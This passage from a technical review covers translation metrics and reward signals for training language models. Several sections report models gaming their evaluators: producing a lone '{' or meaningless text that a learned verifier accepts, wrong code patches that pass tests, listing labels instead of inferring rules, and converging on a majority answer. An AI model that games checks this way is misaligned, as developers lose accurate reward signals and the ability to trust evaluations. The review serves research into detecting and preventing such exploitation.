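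The researchers then damaged good references in seven ways, for example by adding typos, reversing a statement or swapping names, and scored the same translations again. A metric failed if its score went up. On average, chrF failed in 15% of cases, compared with 8% for XCOMET-XXL and 7% for MetricX-24-XXL, both trained metrics. But nearly all of chrF's failures came from swapped names, where it failed 98% of the time. On the other six kinds of damage, it failed in about 1% of cases, compared with 4% to 5% for the trained metrics.

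The result for swapped names is hard to believe. Replacing a name in the reference should normally reduce its overlap with an unchanged translation, but chrF rose by 43 points on average. The way the researchers altered the references may explain this, so the result is weak evidence against chrF. The test also counts a lower score as a success even though the translation has not changed. References in an unrelated language reduced chrF by 40 points, which a user would not want if the translation was good.

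Kim and colleagues also tested natural errors, using German passages with two human translations. They selected 288 passages in which one translation had no marked errors and scored it using the other as the reference. Its average chrF was 59.9 when the reference also had no marked errors and 52.2 when it had some. However, a trained metric that never sees the reference also gave lower scores in the second group, so those passages may have been harder. The WMT25 results are better evidence that string matching depends on good references.

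### Which translations people rated, and what they rated

The organisers of WMT25 also used chrF to choose the passages for human rating. They measured how much the characters differed between the systems' translations of each passage and kept the half of the passages with the largest differences. This removed many passages whose translations differed by only a word or two. chrF is weakest on such passages, because a single wrong word can ruin the meaning while changing few characters.

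The selection could also have hurt chrF, since very different translations may all be correct. Nobody has measured the net effect, which would require rating a random sample of the discarded passages and comparing the metrics on both groups. The selection does not explain why chrF did so much better in Arabic and Bhojpuri than in Russian or Chinese, because the organisers used the same rule for every language.

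The human ratings also have a limitation, as they may not reflect whether a translation is coherent across a whole document. In 14 of the 16 language pairs, annotators marked errors in each passage and gave it a score from 0 to 100. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, tested this method on English to Korean translations, with 18,420 expert annotations. Some documents came from a single translation system, while others combined passages from several. When asked directly, readers correctly picked the single-system document in 87% of trials. Yet the average scores were almost the same, at 86.1 for single-system documents and 86.9 for mixed ones.

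Accuracy at WMT25 means agreement with passage scores, so a metric that ignores consistency across a document, as chrF does when it scores each passage separately, loses little. The trained metrics have no advantage on consistency, because all 14 automatic metrics in the Korean study scored coherent and mixed documents about equally. But a reader of the whole document might prefer a different translation from the one with the higher passage scores.

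### Classical Chinese into English

*Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues, August 2026) tested metrics on a source language that their training ratings did not include. It compared English translations of classical texts with copies that each had one small change. In 1,031 pairs, the change introduced an error, such as "king" for "duke", a missing subject or output in modern Chinese instead of English. In 334 pairs, the change was harmless, such as a different sentence break. A good metric should give a lower score after an error but not after a harmless change.

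Every metric missed some errors, and none reliably detected wrong tenses or titles. The researchers rated MetricX-24, a trained metric, best overall. It responded strongly to wrong pronouns and to missing subjects and objects, even without a reference. However, it did not penalise output in modern Chinese, which chrF penalised more heavily than any other error. Nearly all the metrics tolerated the harmless changes, but BLEU gave lower scores when a name lost a space.

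The result probably makes chrF look worse than it is. The researchers standardized each metric's score drops by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then interpreted negative values as a preference for the faulty translation. Suppose chrF drops by 40 points for output in Chinese and by 2 points for each of seven other errors. The average drop is 6.75, so the seven errors all get negative values even though chrF scored every faulty translation lower.

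The method shows which errors each metric penalises most, but it tells us less about which metric detects more errors. Quinjica and colleagues cite other evidence for the trained metrics, a 2025 study of early Chinese texts in which neural metrics detected artificial errors more reliably than BLEU and chrF.

This seems to conflict with WMT25, where string matching beat trained metrics on unfamiliar languages. A possible explanation is that only the source language was new in the Chinese study. The translations were in English, a language familiar from the metrics' training, whereas at WMT25 they were in Egyptian Arabic or Bhojpuri. The small reward model for English summaries showed a similar difference in 2023, losing much more accuracy when the summaries were in another language than when the articles were. If this explanation is right, the most important thing to check is whether the metric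 was trained on ratings of text in the output language. A separate check that the output is in the right language would also cover a weakness trained metrics showed in both studies.

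## Simple and learned scores as training signals

COMET-22 did much better at WMT25 when the organisers excluded translation systems that developers had probably tuned to similar metrics. Reinforcement learning also tunes a model to a metric, so an evaluator used as a training signal has to stay accurate on the responses it scores highest, including kinds of response that were rare or absent when training began.

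### How optimisation finds an evaluator's mistakes

Suppose the true quality of responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An evaluator measures it perfectly except for one response in 1,000, which is worthless but contains a phrase that earns it a score of 2. The evaluator is right on 99.9% of randomly chosen responses. A developer then samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

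| Responses sampled | Average score of the winner | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.37 |

Choosing the highest-scoring response improves quality up to about 30 samples. With 1,000 samples, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the phrase, and that response is selected. Reinforcement learning can do more damage than selection, because each time the phrase earns a reward, the policy becomes more likely to write it again. Both problems occur whether the evaluator is a neural network or a one-line rule.

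Gao, Schulman and Hilton described overoptimisation of learned reward models in a 2023 paper. As *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, the "gold" reward, which stands for true quality, rises, peaks and then declines as optimisation continues. Later work has found the same curve with AI graders and some simple rules.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how much a learned reward adds to a very simple one. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on three data sets: WebGPT (general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations). In some runs they replaced the reward model with a formula that uses only the response's length:

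Reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length set for each data set, for example 156 tokens (words or parts of words) for WebGPT. A response of that length earns 1, a response half as long earns 0.5, and a response twice as long earns 0, so the rule does not reward length without limit. Training also included the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model.

The table shows how often language models acting as simulated human judges preferred each method's responses to those of the starting model. Each method's average response length in tokens is in brackets. The starting model's responses averaged 100, 203 and 59 tokens.

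| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length reward, no penalty for moving away | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight responses, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward did about as well as the learned reward on all three data sets. Singhal and colleagues warn that the simulated judges may favour longer responses. But such a bias can't fully explain the results on WebGPT and RLCD. On those data sets, picking the longest of eight responses gave longer responses on average than training on the length reward did, yet they won less often.

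The penalty seems to matter more. A model can reach a target length by repeating itself, but its starting version would rarely have written such text, so the penalty lowers the score for repetition. The researchers suggest that the model learned to write more descriptive answers instead. If so, the simple rule worked because the penalty kept the model's answers close to what a pretrained model would write.

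The learned rewards also depended heavily on length. Among responses of similar length before and after training, only 2% of the reward gain remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Balancing the preference data so that longer answers no longer won more often lowered the WebGPT reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing, and the Stack model's from 70% to 61.9%. Balancing may also have left less training data, which could explain part of the drop. Another intervention reduced the WebGPT model's correlation with length from 0.72 to 0.35 and left its accuracy at 62.5%, so the model could learn something besides length.

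These reward models were weak by current standards. On Chatbot Arena comparisons in 2025, two newer ones agreed with users about 12 percentage points more often than a length rule did, so the tie between length and learned rewards may not hold for current models.

### Training on overlap with a reference

BLEU was more competitive in those comparisons, trailing the reward models by only about 3 points when it had five references. Chang and colleagues also averaged the standardised scores of BLEU and a reward model. When BLEU had a single reference, this average agreed with users more often than either score alone.

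They then used BLEU as the reward in training, with an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and compares each response's reward r with the rest of the group:

Advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. From a pool of 50,000 prompts, each model trained once on the 5,000 where its own answers had the lowest BLEU scores. The next table gives average scores on four instruction-following benchmarks, judged by GPT-4.1 mini.

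| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | not given |
| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Training with BLEU as the reward produced nearly 90% of the reward model's gain on the larger Qwen model, 60% on the smaller one, and slightly more than 100% on Llama. Random rewards produced little or no gain, so the training procedure alone does not explain the improvement on the Qwen models.

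Two of the researchers also compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model without knowing which reward had produced which answer. They judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. These figures count ties in favour of BLEU, but they give little sign that the model raised its BLEU score at the expense of quality. The BLEU-trained model was also more accurate than the one trained on a reward model on two of three sets of factual questions.

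BLEU still relies on the references, which the reward model doesn't use. People wrote 45.2% of the references in this experiment, and chatbots wrote the rest. In further runs with references written entirely by language models, BLEU worked about as well as the reward model when the references came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o4-mini. Training a model to imitate the references is a fairer comparison, since it uses the same information as BLEU. BLEU did better than imitation on both Qwen models and slightly worse on Llama, so it only sometimes improves on imitating good references.

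The choice of prompts also favoured BLEU. The researchers selected mostly writing tasks because BLEU had agreed well with people on them. In a new domain, a developer would first need good references, and mathematics would remain a problem. A single pass through 5,000 prompts is also a weak test of what happens when a policy optimises BLEU for a long time.

### Gains from random rewards

Random rewards had little effect on general instruction following, but they have sometimes greatly improved performance in mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Without the random control, researchers would have mistaken most of that improvement for evidence that the reward they were testing worked.

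One explanation is *clipping*, which GRPO and the older PPO use to limit how much a single update can change a response's probability. According to *Spurious Rewards*, clipping creates a bias that strengthens the model's existing habits, even when the rewards carry no information. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its solutions in the style of Python code, which correlates with higher accuracy in this model, and random rewards made it do so more often. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards left performance flat with simpler algorithms but could raise or lower it considerably with PPO and GRPO. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead attributes the effect of clipping mainly to a change in entropy, meaning how varied the model's outputs are.

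Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained the Qwen model on newly generated calculation problems. Its performance improved steadily with correct rewards, showed marginal and unstable gains at most with random rewards, and collapsed rapidly with inverted rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs that Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B had memorised benchmark problems, but found no such signs in Llama or OLMo models.

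The starting model affects the results of training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2, from different points in its development, on identical responses with identical random rewards. The results differed, so the quality of the responses cannot be their only cause.

Researchers still disagree about how much each factor contributes. A gain on an old mathematics benchmark is weak evidence for any reward, simple or learned, unless the study includes a random control or newer problems. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

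### Answer checkers and learned verifiers

For problems with a known answer, the simplest reward comes from a program that checks the final answer. A *learned verifier* uses a language model for this check and can match equivalent answers such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". Both methods can reject correct answers (false negatives) or accept wrong ones (false positives).

Suppose that errors occur at random. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 1 − FN, where FN is the false-negative rate, and a wrong answer earns FP, the false-positive rate. The difference between the two is the signal that training can use:

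J = 1 − FN − FP

Gupta and Joshi cite error rates for both kinds of checker on MATH-500, from which J follows.

| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |

In theory, random errors mainly slow learning as long as J is above zero, and several experiments support this. In one, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which lowers J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when the rewards were reversed on 30% of the questions, so some models tolerate much less noise than the formula suggests.

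Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are far more damaging. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, a checker that wrongly accepted any response containing "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. With a checker that wrongly accepted any response beginning with "Certainly", accuracy stayed at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. The damage depended on how much reward the trigger added and how often the policy wrote it before training.

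*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared rule-based and learned checkers on fixed responses and in training. Three rule-based checkers were right over 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but on average they recognised only 86% of correct answers, and less than 60% in general science. They also missed more correct answers when the responses came from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers can take more forms.

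The researchers then had a language model recheck only the answers that the rules rejected. The policy trained with this hybrid averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the policy trained with the rules alone, and took about a quarter longer to train. On general science, it scored 3.6 points higher.

Fine-tuning the language model to verify answers made it more accurate on a fixed set of responses but worse as a training signal. It recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%. After about 450 rounds of training against it, however, the policy's reward rose sharply while its accuracy, as judged independently by GPT-4o, began to fall. The policy had learned to produce answers that the verifier wrongly accepted, such as a single "{" or a long stretch of meaningless text.

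The verifier that the policy exploited wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and misleading text in an answer can steer that reasoning. A learned verifier that gave only a verdict did not have this weakness. Its average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training, and each of the six types of prepared trick that the paper details fooled it at most 1.1% of the time. One of those types led a general mathematics model with seven billion parameters to accept a wrong answer in up to 61.6% of cases.

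Accuracy on fixed responses is therefore a poor guide to which checker will work best in training. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, a verifier that was far more accurate than a rule-based checker improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. They also cite a checklist-based grader that was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench but produced better policies when used for training.

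### Correct answers and good conversation

An answer checker scores only the final answer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), the task was to apply a written policy to a case, and a program could compute the correct decision and identify the reasons that mattered to it. A reward based only on the decision did no better than chance at picking the more faithful of two explanations. The study also simulated a concept shift with a checker whose copy of the policy lacked one rule, as might happen after an update. That checker gave the wrong decision in 10.1% of 124,416 cases.

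Reward models cover more of what makes a response good than simple scores do, but one might expect them to be worse for teaching mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm and the same number of prompts, 5,000, in every run. Only the choice of prompts and the reward varied. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure open-ended conversation.

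| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | Code (MBPP) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 71.6% | 44.1% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | Answer checker | 79.8% | 61.1% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 57.6% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 56.4% | 61.2% | 79.4% |
| Half of each | Checker for mathematics, reward model for chat | 81.0% | 59.6% | 46.5% | 76.3% |

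On mathematics prompts, training with the reward model improved mathematics almost as much as training with the answer checker, although the reward model had no access to the right answers. Its results were slightly worse on code and on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. Training on chat prompts with a reward model also improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics prompts did, and it improved conversation far more. No run combined chat prompts with an answer checker, because most chat requests have no single right answer.

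The similar gains in mathematics may partly reflect abilities the model already had, which almost any training would have brought out. The main comparison did not include random rewards, and Qwen3-8B, a closely related model, showed signs of having memorised benchmark problems. However, average accuracy across the 2024 to 2026 AIME exams also rose, and some of those exams are newer than the model.

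The advantage in conversation is less open to such doubts, but its size depends on the judge. On AlpacaEval 2, the chat-trained model led the one trained with the answer checker by 31 points when Qwen2-72B was the judge and by 13 when Gemini 3.8 Flash was. The reward model was clearly better for conversation, but how much better is uncertain. Unlike the BLEU experiment, this study didn't test a reference-based rule for chat, so it doesn't show that chat needs a learned reward.

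### Rules that a language model checks

*AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) combines a reward model with explicit rules. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, explained why one response was better than the other in each of 256 pairs. It then turned its explanations into rules, such as avoiding claims that the context does not support, and merged the duplicates. During training, a smaller language model checked whether each response satisfied each rule. The rule score was the share of rules satisfied, a form of tallying, and the researchers added it to the reward model's score.

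The resulting policy won 21.6% of length-adjusted comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, while the best policy trained without the rules won 16.8%. Over two passes through the data, ordinary GRPO training with the reward model began to lose quality after step 52, but the version with rules did not. Another version without the rules, with settings adjusted to control length, also avoided the decline on familiar prompts. Each of these measurements used only 128 prompts, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

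Much of the benefit may have come from one simple cue, conciseness. The checking model's instructions required a response to be concise as well as satisfy the rule. In two tests that removed that wording, the scaling of the rule score, or both, the win rate fell to 16.5% and 14.5%, about the same as without any rules.

A model can still learn to exploit a list of rules when a language model checks whether its responses follow them. Yang and colleagues trained a model with eight billion parameters on medical questions, each with its own list of criteria (a *rubric*). GPT-4o mini decided which criteria a response met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it met. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the trained model's responses to a separate set of difficult medical questions, using criteria written by physicians.

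Both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. The stronger judge is also an AI grader, so its score only estimates true quality. A fixed bias in either judge would explain a constant gap, but not why one score fell while the other rose.

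To address this, the researchers leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, a method they call *rubric dropout*. They score all responses to a given prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stays fair. The policy is then no longer guaranteed a reward at every step for satisfying an easy criterion such as "well-organized". Unlike a simple rule that always ignores the same information, rubric dropout uses every criterion at some point in training.

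| Stronger judge's score | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, all criteria | 31.2% | 67.5% |
| Steps 400–600, all criteria | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| Steps 400–600, about 30% left out | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| Steps 400–600, about 50% left out | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropout reduced the later decline but did not prevent it. Stopping at the peak would have worked better in both subjects, especially science. But finding the peak requires repeatedly checking the policy with a better judge than the one used for training, and the better judge costs about 20 times as much here.

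### How policies exploit simple rules

Rules that don't use a language model can also be exploited if they measure something other than the goal. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker found program changes that were known to be wrong but passed the software tests on 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. In another study, policies had to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the checker tested only the labels they predicted. Some policies learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding the rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

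Majority voting, which works well for choosing among solutions, can also deteriorate when used as a reward. The policy answers a question several times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the most common one, so no answer key is needed. At the start of one experiment, the most common answer was right only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. When the most common answer was wrong, few answers matched it, and most wrong answers therefore correctly earned no reward. This training can produce large gains on small sets of problems. But the easiest way to earn the reward is to give the same answer every time, whether or not it is right. In one longer run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the rewards themselves kept rising.

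A preference for short answers can fail even faster. In *PACE*, Feng, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to make reasoning models use fewer tokens. For comparison, they trained a model with a fixed formula that penalised a response for being longer than others to the same question. Its answers became shorter, but after about 150 training steps its accuracy on the training problems collapsed. Its scores on three mathematics benchmarks were only 4 to 6 points below the original model's, possibly because the researchers tested a version from before the collapse. In another comparison, with a different length penalty and no safeguards, accuracy was 96% on the easiest problems but 7% on the hardest.

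Brevity is a good sign on an easy problem and often a bad one on a hard problem, where skipping steps leads to mistakes. Feng and colleagues therefore made the penalty depend on ρ, the share of the policy's own attempts at a problem that succeed. They multiplied the penalty by

α = 1 − cos(πρ / 2)

The full penalty applies when every attempt succeeds, 29% of it when half succeed, and none when all fail. The method also protects the opening steps of the reasoning early in training. With both changes, a seven-billion-parameter model used 55.7% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose slightly, from 68.9% to 69.5%. The length rule became useful again, but it needed an answer key to show which attempts had succeeded.

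## Detecting failure in deployment

Developers can spot an evaluator's mistakes immediately when they have an answer key, but most deployed evaluators score responses that have no key. They return a number for every input, however unusual. A developer who wants a warning can look for inputs that differ from the training data or for wrong verdicts.

Unfamiliar inputs and wrong verdicts can each occur without the other. The reward model trained on Python code still judged answers about US history well, while a new policy on medical questions makes an evaluator's verdicts wrong without changing its inputs. Unlabelled inputs are enough to detect unfamiliarity, but detecting wrong verdicts requires some known correct verdicts to compare against, or an assumption that replaces them.

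### Scores from the evaluator itself

The cheapest warning uses only the rewards. LeVine and colleagues adapted the *energy score*, which researchers had used to spot unfamiliar inputs to classifiers. For a pair of responses with rewards r₁ and r₂,

Energy = −log(e^r₁ + e^r₂)

Rewards of 2 and 1 give an energy of −2.31, and rewards of −1 and −2 give 0.69. The method treats high energy as a sign of unfamiliar input, on the theory that a network's outputs are larger for inputs that resemble its training data. A developer calculates the energy of familiar pairs, sets a threshold and flags new pairs above it.

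The next table shows how well this separated translated text from the English originals in the 2023 experiment on summaries. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Translated text | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Articles | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| Both | 77.1% | 60.2% |

The last column is the share of normal inputs that a developer would flag in order to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. (Many papers instead define this measure as the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses when the threshold accepts 95% of normal ones. The detector would be poor by that definition too.) If 50 of 1,000 pairs were unfamiliar, then even at the lowest false-alarm rate in the table, the developer would catch about 48 of them but also flag about 570 normal pairs, so fewer than 8% of the flagged pairs would be unfamiliar.

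It is also unclear what an absolute energy level means. Bradley-Terry rewards have no fixed zero, and as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out, the zero can even differ from prompt to prompt. Adding 3 to rewards of 2 and 1 leaves the probability of preferring the first response at 73%, but moves the energy from −2.31 to −5.31. Writing m for the average of the two rewards and d for their difference makes the problem visible:

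Energy = −m − log(e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2))

The model's confidence and its training loss both depend only on d. Any information that energy adds to confidence therefore comes from m, which the loss does not constrain. LeVine and colleagues found that energy detected scrambled text better than confidence did, so m carried some information in their model. But the level of m depends on incidental features of training, such as the starting weights, so the developer has to set the energy threshold relative to the same model's scores on familiar inputs and reset it after retraining.

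The energy score will also tend to miss overoptimised responses, although LeVine and colleagues did not test this. A response that exploits the reward model looks familiar because it earns a high reward. Two ordinary but poor responses earn low rewards, so they have high energy and look unfamiliar.

In the same experiment, confidence fell as it should on very strange summaries but stayed too high on mildly strange ones. The invented figures below show how this affects an alarm that goes off when average confidence drops below 70%.

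| Responses | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80% | 80% |
| Mildly strange | 78% | 62% |
| Very strange | 55% | 53% |

The alarm flags only very strange responses, which anyone would notice after reading a few. It misses mildly strange ones, where the model is wrong more often than its confidence implies. The energy score does not solve this problem, because it also detects large shifts more easily than small ones.

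Some errors can't be detected by examining the evaluator alone. A process reward model predicts the chance that a partial solution will end in a correct answer, which depends on the model that finishes the solution. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) therefore separates the reward model's misprediction from the error caused by a change in that model. Suppose the reward model predicts 80%, the model that produced its training data would succeed 70% of the time, and the model now in use would succeed 40% of the time. Ten points of the error are misprediction, and 30 come from the change of model. Better confidence estimates could reveal at most the 10 points of misprediction. The paper also found that overestimation was worse on problems from outside the training distribution.

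*Conformal prediction* offers a firmer guarantee for familiar data. A developer measures the evaluator's errors on held-out labelled cases and sets margins wide enough to cover a chosen share of them, such as 90%. The margins will cover about the same share of errors on new cases from the same source. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses this method to give each reward its own margin. Its held-out cases come from the training distribution, and the paper warns that a severe shift during policy training may make the margins unreliable.

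### Disagreement among evaluators

Reward models trained on the same data may agree on familiar inputs but diverge on new ones. For each task and model size, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds, using five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds. On familiar pairs of summaries, the accuracy of the three-billion-parameter models had a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Disagreement also grew as a policy was trained against one of the models, so it may be a useful warning signal.

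Reward models trained on pairwise preferences have no fixed zero, which also makes it hard to compare rewards across models. If one model gives two responses rewards of 2 and 1 and another gives them 7 and 6, the models agree completely about the preference, but their rewards differ by 5. Comparing the gaps between responses avoids this problem. To compare rewards for single responses, developers can add a penalty on (r₁ + r₂)² during training, which pulls the average reward of each pair towards zero.

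*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, three of them based on disagreement among variants of a model. No method was best in every case. The network's size and starting weights mattered more than the choice of method, and several methods did much better when the network had already been trained as a reward model. The study used fixed test data, so it doesn't show how reliable the estimates remain as a policy changes.

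Disagreement among reward models doesn't reveal mistakes they all make. In one of Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. In another experiment, a policy trained to write factually consistent summaries learned to leave out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. The researchers suggest that ensemble members disagree about borderline cases but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their training data.

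Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this into a formula. Suppose that each of J evaluators makes an error with a shared part c and an individual part u, all independent of one another. If disagreement means the variance of the scores around their average, then

Error variance of the average score = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

Expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

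The table applies this to two panels of four evaluators. Each evaluator has the same total error variance.

| Panel | Var(c) | Var(u) | Error variance of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only individual errors | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Mostly shared errors | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.925 | 0.075 |

The panel with mostly shared errors disagrees a tenth as much, but the error variance of its average score is almost four times as high.

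Afrin and Shihab also prove that scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the evaluators share. If a response were one point worse and every evaluator overrated it by one point more, the scores would stay the same. Detecting such an error takes outside evidence, such as a human label or an exact answer check. Another AI judge is a doubtful substitute. They found that the scores of two held-out judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

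Shared errors are common in practice. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The right answer was the majority view of 100 annotators. The average correlation φ between two models' errors was 0.39, which determines how many independent votes k judges are worth:

Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

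Because their errors were correlated, nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding similar judges could not raise this number above 1/φ, or about 2.6, where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On pairs from RewardBench, the nine were equivalent to 2.0 independent judges. Afrin and Shihab similarly found that four evaluators were equivalent to about 1.5. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helps, because in Kohli's data errors were only slightly more correlated within model families than between them.

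Disagreement among the judges still helped predict errors. The majority verdict was wrong on 36.9% of questions where at least one judge dissented and on 9.1% of those where all nine agreed. But independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on only about 0.02% of the unanimous questions. All nine judges agreed on 29 of the panel's 280 wrong verdicts.

Disagreement may also be a better signal of error in comparisons than in estimates of absolute quality. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied language models that simulate users and found that they shared 58% of their error variance. Disagreement among the models separated valid from invalid estimates of a difference with an AUROC of 0.87, which was 0.16 higher than for estimates of a level, probably because an error common to both sides of a comparison cancels out.

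### Distance from the training data

A developer can also measure how unusual a response is, usually from the network's internal state rather than the words. The Bayesian method in *RewardUQ* records how much the internal states of chosen and rejected responses differed along each direction. If the training pairs differed a lot along one direction and hardly at all along another, the method assigns much higher uncertainty to rewards that depend on the second. Unlike an ensemble, it can assign high uncertainty even where several models would extrapolate the same way.

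Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, built a selection rule that distrusts unfamiliar responses:

- Collect typical responses from the policy, without labels.
- Train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal state for each of them.
- For a new response, measure how badly the small network does. A large error suggests an unfamiliar response.
- Subtract a multiple λ of this error from the reward, and keep the response with the highest result.

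They tested the rule on solutions from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The small network was trained only on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, so the harder MATH-500 problems and the general reasoning tasks in BigBench-Hard were out of distribution. Each cell gives the accuracy with the best number of sampled responses, then the accuracy with 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
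|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty for unfamiliarity alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, combining the reward with the penalty worked best. On the two unfamiliar tasks, the penalty alone, which selects the most typical response, did better than either method that used the reward. This rule measures something simple, but it uses the reward model's internal states to do so. With 512 samples on GSM8K, the penalty alone scored 79.8% using those states and 72.9% using the states of a random network.

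Formatting may explain part of the result. In the main example, the reward model scored a long, wrong solution that ignored the required answer format above a short, correct one that followed it, while the penalty favoured the correct one. A programmatic check could have caught the missing format without a neural network. The penalty also applies to responses that are unusual because they are exceptionally good.

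Versions of the small network that reproduced the internal states more accurately selected slightly worse answers, apparently because they were also accurate on unfamiliar responses and so no longer distinguished them from familiar ones.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A developer who knows that inputs are unfamiliar still doesn't know how many verdicts are wrong. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed a simple way to estimate this, called *average thresholded confidence*, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. The developer first measures accuracy on labelled familiar data, say 80%, then finds the confidence level that 80% of those cases exceed. The share of new cases above that level is the estimated accuracy, so if 65% exceed it, the estimate is 65%.

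On image and text classification benchmarks, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method assumes that the share of verdicts above a fixed confidence threshold still roughly matches the share that are correct. If an evaluator stays confident on mildly strange responses while its accuracy falls, as in LeVine and colleagues' experiment, the estimate will be too high.

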